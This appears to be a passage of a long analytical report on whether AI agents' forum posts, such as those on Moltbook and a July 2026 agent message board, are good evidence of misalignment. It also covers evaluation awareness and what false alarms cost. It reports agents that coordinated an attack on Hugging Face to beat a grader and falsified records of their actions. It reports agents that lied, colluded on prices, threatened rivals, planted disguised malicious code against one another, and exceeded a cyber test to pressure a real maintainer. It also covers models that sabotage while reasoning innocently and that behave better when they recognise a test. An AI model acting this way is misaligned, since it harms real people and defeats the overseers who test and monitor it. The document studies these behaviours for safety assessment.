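In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport disputes the evidence itself. He points to studies in which models' written reasoning did not match how they had reached their answers, and to research suggesting that models write more about rebellious AI when a prompt mentions that they are AIs. He thinks it "borders on research malpractice" to treat selected excerpts as signs of a malicious mind, and he prefers to call agents "prompt loops". He first described the swarm as an ordinary case of one program delegating work to others,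 but corrected this on 1 September after reading the METR findings more closely.

Newport is right that an excerpt can't establish a motive. However, the investigators also had the agents' actions, which matched the reasoning. Agents that wrote about a strict grader spent days trying to deal with one. Science fiction doesn't explain the content very well either, since fictional robots seldom rebel over how they are graded. In an earlier post, *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, Newport argued that such systems were designed to break into servers. They were designed to have that skill, but the instructions for this test limited each agent to one specified weakness in one piece of software.

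Rao thinks the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own. To test whether written reasoning matters, he proposes changing only what an agent has written and seeing whether its actions change. Researchers could run a similar test on the agents' false belief that a grader would read their transcripts, by telling agents that no grader would. If those agents simply submitted their answers, the attack was a means to a score. If they attacked anyway, the case for Cotra's concern about larger ambitions would be much stronger.

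### Comparison with Moltbook

| | Moltbook | The July 2026 board |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | People could post as agents, and nobody knows how many did | Investigators found the likely sender of 99 out of 100 sampled messages |
| Records of action | The public record contains only posts and votes | Transcripts record what agents did, with small-scale falsification in about 7% |
| Private reasoning | Not public | Included in the transcripts |
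| Content | Some contempt for humans and calls for autonomy | Mostly technical requests, ideas and results, many about cheating |

Knowing who wrote a message is most useful when the writer's instructions are also known, which was rarely the case on Moltbook. The instructions to OpenAI's agents are known, and the attack plainly went beyond them, so an assessor can rule out the explanation that fitted ChaosGPT, that a person had asked for the harm. Names on the July board were not completely reliable, however. After one agent accidentally posted as another, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who they were.

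The agents' private reasoning may have been unusually candid. Agents that wanted to falsify the record of their actions showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, and one agent wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. If later models learn to write their reasoning for a reader, as they would a forum post, it could become a less reliable guide to their plans.

An assessor would have had almost no warning from the tone of the messages. Agents wrote "please", "thanks", "congrats" and "goodluck" to one another while they worked on the attack. A keyword search for contempt, like the ones researchers ran on Moltbook, would probably have found very little. A search for agents sharing credentials, or asking one another to tamper with a test, would have found the plot within hours of the board's first message.

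## How developers and evaluators treated agent talk

Developers and evaluators have mostly judged models by their actions, not by what agents write to one another. The companies connected with Moltbook treated it as a product, and published risk assessments rely on tests, incidents, private reasoning and internal activity. But many models now recognise tests, so posts from a forum not designed as a test look more valuable as evidence.

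### What the companies did about Moltbook

On 3 February 2026, six days after Moltbook opened, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at a technology summit in San Francisco. According to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026), he played down the forum but said that bots acting on their own offered a glimpse of the future. The Jerusalem Post quotes him: "Moltbook maybe (is a passing fad) but OpenClaw is not." By mid-March OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, according to a Cisco blog post (2026).

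Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said in an Instagram Q&A that he didn't find Moltbook "particularly interesting", though the idea of people sneaking in and posing as bots amused him, and Meta bought the forum anyway. A company can buy a forum, or hire the programmer behind its agents, without judging whether the agents' hostility is sincere, so an assessor shouldn't treat either decision as reassurance.

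Anthropic's models powered many of the agents. Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic Labs, said at the same summit that most people were not yet ready to give AI full autonomy over their computers. His point was about access, and would apply even if every post on the forum were friendly.

Anthropic changed a model's training because of how its agents treated one another in a staged test. In Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed business-specific training and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

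Anthropic treated agents' threats to simulated rivals as part of a fault worth fixing, even though the threats were only text. Unlike Moltbook's readers, Anthropic knew the agents' instructions and could rerun the simulation after changing the training.

### Tests of agents in groups

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards. In the summary of its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists multi-agent tasks among the model's capabilities, next to software engineering and life-sciences research. The summary for Claude Opus 5 also lists "multi-agent orchestration", which generally means one agent directing others. These tests measure how well agents work together.

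In late August 2026, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, counted the multi-agent tests in system cards. He found only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card. His count leaves out the free conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic described in 2025. If the count is otherwise right, no system card by then had tested whether agents turn hostile on a forum. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 may go further, since Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section he calls "The Anti-Swarm" among its alignment tests.

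Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one experiment in which 45 agents used a forum to coordinate a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Anthropic scored the agents by the number of new flaws they found. Agents running on Mythos Preview found 266.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

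Anthropic ran this scenario 120 times per model and classified each run by how the conflict ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The truce rate understates how aggressively Mythos 5 acted, because in some runs it locked the other agents out before making peace.

The agents' own words helped to explain the fights. One agent running on Opus 4.8 planned to give a hostile script an innocuous name, which shows that the disguise was deliberate. Another apologised: "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." In many of the runs that ended peacefully, agents that apologised also removed their malicious code. The apologies would have been much weaker evidence without that removal, which an assessor can check.

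A pricing experiment by Anthropic shows that an assessor can infer little from agents' silence. Three to eight agents with the same costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, in friendly language about coordinating "who covers which niches". When it removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

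The same study gives a new example of why similar posts by copies of one model don't count as separate evidence. Anthropic gave agents in a writing workshop no guidance on subject matter, yet several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

### The evidence behind a risk estimate

Anthropic starts the evidence section of its April 2026 alignment risk update with how people use its models, its experience with earlier models, and possible sources of misalignment. Its system cards add test results and measurements of internal activity. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5 card that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Internal measurements indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was crossing a line. This finding concerns something the model did, and the internal measurements help to interpret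 it.

METR's reviewers gave little weight to signs of good character. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. On that reasoning, even a forum where agents were always polite would have lowered their estimate very little, and their reassurance will weaken as models improve. The review is limited because the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

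Incidents carry more weight, and one led two organisations to ask how far to trust a model's own account of itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it pressured a volunteer maintainer to try to get malicious code into real software. Anderson adds that copies of the model coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

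*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

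The UK AISI team recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. This weakens the defence that an agent was only role-playing when it did something harmful, since it may have had no better grounds for believing it was in a story than Mythos 5 had. The recommendation is less help in interpreting a forum post, because the agent may have done nothing beyond writing it.

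Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for other incidents. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for web addresses and other traces of an internet connection, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. Scanning for connections was a sensible way to find break-ins, but the search can't show how often Claude writes hostile text, because it would have missed any in the roughly 98% of transcripts that the scan didn't flag.

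Evaluators read what models write and pay particular attention when private reasoning and public statements differ. In its tests of Mythos Preview, UK AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun some sabotage, then looked for cases where a model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute did not know why. Readers of Moltbook saw only the posts, so they could not make this comparison.

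Private reasoning may also become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected.

### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness might look harmless in tests and behave differently after release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A few months earlier, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness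 of the test and fell when they added it.

Published figures for this awareness vary greatly, mostly because they measure different things. The Opus 4.6 figures below come from UK AISI tests cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The Mythos Preview figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Forkast reported Apollo's results for the OpenAI models. The latest figures, for Mythos 5.2, come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which quotes Anthropic's system card, and from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

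| Model | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified a test | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Disclosed that it thought it was in a test | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Privately considered that it might be in a test | 29% |
| GPT-5.5, an intermediate version | Put into words that it was in an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Put into words that it was in an alignment test | 16% |
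| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Considered that it might be in an alignment test | 96% |

The fall from 43% to 16% between the two OpenAI models is not necessarily good news, because a model that mentions being tested less often may still recognize tests just as often. Opus 4.6, for example, identified tests more often than its predecessor (80% against 72%) but disclosed this less often (2.3% against 11%).

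The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is the most worrying number in the table, because it covers cases where awareness appeared to affect what the model did. Anthropic's three previous models scored between 32% and 36% on the same measure. But cheema points out that the card includes almost no information about how the behaviour changed, so the tests could understate or overstate the model's risk.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs told them in an opening line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single environment,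 and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents behave in tests and in real use when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the safe choice less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions.

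These findings are consistent if models respond to what they infer a test rewards. A model that infers it is being graded on persistence may continue past a warning it would obey in real work, while one that infers the test is about its conduct will stop. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned behaviour, so it both revealed the test and hinted at its purpose. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which supports this explanation.

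An invented example shows how much awareness can cost an assessor when a misaligned model hides. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 50% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 5% of those it does, while a well-behaved model misbehaves in 1% of both. If the misaligned model recognises a share *r* of tests, then

chance that it passes one test = (1 − *r*) × 0.5 + *r* × 0.95.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% estimate of misalignment and sees one clean result. If the model never recognises tests, the assessor can lower the estimate to about 5%. If it recognises half of them, the estimate falls only to 7.5%. If it recognises 96% of them, the estimate falls only to 9.5%, so the result is almost no evidence against misalignment.

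### Whether talk "in the wild" is better evidence

Forum talk appears to have an advantage over tests as evidence of misalignment. No developer set up Moltbook to check its models' alignment, so the agents had less reason to behave better than usual. OpenAI uses similar reasoning in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, which describes a way to test a new model on real past conversations, partly because models behave differently when they infer that they are in a test. Researchers remove identifying details from each conversation, keep its opening fixed and have the new model continue from there.

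However, an agent outside a test may still think it is in one. Mythos 5 concluded that real people were simulated, though this happened during an exercise that was supposed to be a simulation. A forum where lobster-themed agents start religions may seem less real to a model than an ordinary inbox, and a post doesn't show what the agent believed about its setting.

An agent on a forum also knows that it has an audience, and the votes give it a reason to please that audience. If Hsu and Arnesen are right that what a model thinks the goal is matters more than whether it is being tested, replacing a grader with a crowd doesn't make the model candid. An agent that thinks its readers want drama may write dramatic posts.

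This is a good reply to anyone who treats the posts as confessions, but it is weaker against Wei Dai's argument, which depends only on training having failed to prevent the behaviour. A company that doesn't want its model to call for human extinction presumably doesn't want it to do so to win approval either.

In its comparison with real use, OpenAI also examined agents' decisions, which forum posts usually don't show. When an agent meets a warning during real work, researchers can see whether it stops or carries on. A post about resisting humans involves no such choice unless the agent also had a way to resist.

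Researchers could adapt the replay method to find out how much the audience matters. Owners would volunteer the full contexts in which their agents had written hostile posts. A model would then write the next entry many times, told in some runs that the public would read it, in others that only other agents would, and in others that it was for a private diary nobody would read. If, for example, 20% of the public entries were hostile but only 1% of the diary entries were, the audience would explain most of the hostility. If the rate stayed near 20% in the diary, performing for readers would be a poor explanation, and the researchers could then give the same agent a warning and see whether it obeys.

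## What false alarms cost

Until someone runs that experiment, anyone who finds a hostile post has to decide whether to raise the alarm without knowing what caused the post. If a frightening screenshot spreads and the post turns out to be fake or to have no consequences, people may take the next warning less seriously, even if the danger is real that time. On Moltbook the alarm did spread, and much of it proved unfounded within days. There is far less evidence that people discounted later warnings as a result.

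### How one story spread

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, and within days a story began that agents were trying to talk in secret. Reason (2026) describes a widely shared screenshot in which an agent asked, "Why do we communicate in English at all?" In another, an agent seemed to suggest that bots needed private spaces. According to Platformer, agents proposed a language of their own after one complained that "the humans are screenshotting us".

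According to the Daily Dot, Elon Musk shared Andrej Karpathy's post about the forum on Saturday 31 January and added, "Just the very early stages of the singularity". The same day, Harlan Stewart reported that two of the three most viral screenshots were linked to marketers and the third was fake.

The correction was therefore available almost from the start, but the story kept spreading. By 2 February the New York Post had run the headline "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall", and the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat had used Moltbook in a warning about AI. Landymore noted near the end of *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans* that some of the popular screenshots were fakes, which anyone who saw only the headline would have missed.

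The coverage then reversed. On 2 February, Fortune (2026) quoted the security firm Wiz's conclusion that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and the next day Kahn compared the scare to the one over Facebook's bots in 2017. By 7 February, the headline of Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't* treated the matter as settled. A day later, Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) said the viral posts were "human-written, not AI".

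By then the correction had gone further than the evidence. An AI-written summary on NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots* said the platform had "mostly human posts", but nobody has established who wrote most of the posts. The summary also dated the forum's launch to January 2024, two years too early.

The story was still circulating months later. On 29 June the Ukrainian site InternetUA retold both the scare and Kahn's correction in *ШІ не захопив світ, але проблема вже існує* ("AI hasn't taken over the world, but the problem already exists", 2026). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

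### What tornado warnings show

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and studies conflict on whether this causes a "cry wolf" effect.

The most serious evidence of harm comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which covers tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The study did not observe what people did when they heard a warning.

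In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done within a month of a severe storm. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. The coefficient was −0.020. If the researchers measured false alarms in percentage points, ten extra points would cut the odds of acting by about 18%, lowering a person's chance of acting from 60% to 55%, for example.

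The cause of this is unclear, because people hardly noticed the false alarms. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most areas had a false alarm rate above 50%. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to take shelter. But the average rate in these counties was about 87%, so the surveys may have included too few people with reliable warnings to show the effect of reliability.

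An experiment avoids some of these problems. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, with advice from a computer program that was sometimes wrong. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, people followed the advice less often when nine added false alarms brought the total to 38 out of 56 recommendations to salt, though the effect was moderate. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not help, but telling people the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions.

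Together, these studies make a modest cry-wolf effect plausible. The effect may be smaller for AI, because tornado warnings come from one agency, while the Moltbook alarm came from investors, newspapers and strangers on X. Someone who stops trusting the New York Post on AI may still trust METR.

But the effect could also be larger, because people distinguish between kinds of false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what the term meant, 41.1% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, and 35.2% described a warning without just cause, including deliberate lies. A faked screenshot is a deliberate lie, so an alarm based on one may reduce trust more than an alarm about a real post that led nowhere, though the study did not test this.

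### Whether people used Moltbook to dismiss later warnings

The Hugging Face attack was a natural test of whether Moltbook had damaged the credibility of AI warnings. Five months after the scare over secret channels that didn't exist, agents really had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. If the damage had been done, someone might have cited Moltbook as a reason to ignore the new warning. There appears to be no published case of a politician or prominent commentator doing so, in July or afterwards.

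Many people took the attack seriously at once. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which called the incident "unprecedented". That week, a pair of US lawmakers also proposed a law under which any company building the strongest AI models must have a way to switch them off. Simon Willison, who had called most of Moltbook "complete slop", titled his account *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). Dismissing the earlier scare evidently didn't stop him from recognising a real incident.

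Other people did dismiss the attack. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton describes replies he received on Bluesky. Some called the attack a marketing stunt, some said that software has no intent, and one said the model had been "trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". The last reply closely resembles the usual explanation of Moltbook's posts, which reasonably explained why agents wrote about rebellion but doesn't justify ignoring a break-in.

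The resemblance doesn't show that Moltbook taught anyone to respond this way. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* points out that Newton's critics were pseudonymous and not experts. It accepts the evidence of a severe breach but expresses sympathy for the doubters, because the AI industry's boosters make extravagant promises. Those promises could have caused the same disbelief without Moltbook.

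Better-informed sceptics disputed how OpenAI presented the attack, but not that it happened. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He also thought the company had been "completely reckless" with its models, so his scepticism gives little reason to worry less.

The most prominent dismissal came on 14 September, when President Trump called AI risk a hoax. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that Trump also asked why AI bosses would want regulation. His question suggests that he distrusted the companies' motives, and there is no sign that Moltbook played a part in his dismissal.

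The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the scare did no damage, since people who stop listening to warnings seldom explain why. Polls on AI risk can't settle the question either, because a change in public concern during 2026 could have come from the July attack, job losses or many other things. It would be more useful to run an experiment that shows half of the participants the Moltbook scare and its correction, then gives everyone the same account of the Hugging Face attack and compares how seriously the two groups take it. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

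### The case for raising the alarm anyway

In *The First AI Social Network Is a Warning Shot*, Alex Kantrowitz (2026) accepted that the forum was mostly role-play and that people had written some of the posts, but he thought the scare was a useful warning about people's behaviour. Thousands of people had connected agents with some control of their computers to an insecure website, which suggested to him that many would hand control to AI whatever the consequences. He also quoted Elia Zaitsev of the security firm CrowdStrike, who said that one poisoned prompt could spread through a swarm of agents in seconds.

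This argument doesn't depend on whether any agent meant what it wrote, so debunking the screenshots does not weaken it. On this view, Moltbook did little harm and showed people what to fix before stronger agents arrived. Some of that did happen, since Wiz found the exposed database and helped Moltbook close it. But such a warning is only useful if people learn from it. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents using a message board and advised that the test need not stop.

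Another argument is that the dispute over fake screenshots distracted from a real risk. Even if every screenshot was forged, agents already had at least one working tool for private messages, and the forum claimed to have nearly three million agents. With that many, the argument goes, nobody can be confident that none is plotting in private or copying itself. This is a good reason to investigate private channels between agents, but it doesn't show how often agents misuse them. Most registered agents apparently never posted, and having a tool for private messages doesn't mean any agent has used it to plot.

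A careless correction can also do harm by convincing people that all agent misbehaviour is fake. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (2024), an experiment on search engines, shows how this might happen. A banner warning about the reputation of sources lowered people's trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47, while a banner saying only that results were changing quickly had no effect. The claim that "Moltbook is fake" resembles the first banner because it casts doubt on everything from the forum, including accurate reports that agents were following strangers' instructions.

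Stewart avoided this mistake. After tracing the screenshots, he told the Associated Press that agents acting autonomously were "not science fiction" and that the industry was making fairly quick progress towards much more powerful ones (*Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*, carried by The Independent).

### Comparing the two errors

Raising a false alarm and dismissing a real danger can both reduce trust. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. Inaccuracy included both false alarms and missed tornadoes.

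Missing a real event may be worse than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although the feared eruption never came. The failures to warn at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism.

How confident a researcher should be before warning the public depends on how much a false alarm reduces the response to the next warning. Suppose that 60% of people would act on a warning, and that one discredited alarm would lower this to 55% the next time. Suppose also that a real danger will come later in any case and would do as much damage as the one the researcher now suspects. If *p* is the probability that the present danger is real, a warning is worthwhile when

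*p* × 60 > (1 − *p*) × 5,

or when *p* is above about 7.7%. If silence about a real danger would also lower the later response by five points, the threshold falls slightly, to 7.1%. If a discredited alarm would instead cut the later response from 60% to 40%, the original threshold rises to 25%. And if Lim and colleagues are right that false alarms have no such effect, even a small chance of danger justifies a warning.

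These figures are invented, but a single screenshot would rarely raise the estimated probability of misalignment to even the lower thresholds. In the earlier example, a manifesto raised it only from 1% to 3%.

The researcher does, however, have options between raising a public alarm and staying silent. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* (2026) argues that more false alarms are acceptable for precautions that take few resources, such as reviewing a laboratory's readiness, than for those that take many. For a hostile post, the equivalent of that review is asking the operator for the agent's logs. Withdrawing a model from use would require much stronger evidence.

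### What a careful public claim would include

Anyone making a careful claim should state who wrote the text, which model produced it, what instructions the agent had and what the agent did next, and should note anything unknown. Wijk and colleagues went further in their report on the Hugging Face attack. They opened with the dates it covered, said whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and listed related incidents they had not investigated. Readers can therefore tell which later discoveries would contradict the report and which would only add to it.

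A careful version of the secret-channel story might have read: "An agent has called for private messaging between agents. Its user makes an app for that purpose. We don't know which model it runs on or what its instructions were, and we have found no case of an agent using the app against its owner." Stewart's findings would not have discredited this version, because it already includes the agent's link to the app's maker.

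It would also have attracted far fewer readers than "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall". That matters if the danger is real and many people need to hear about it quickly. But admitting uncertainty doesn't have to weaken a warning. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that came with a probability, and a 2023 briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre says that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust. A researcher who thinks there is a 3% chance that a post reflects real hostility can say so, explain what would change the estimate, and publish the logs if the operator agrees.
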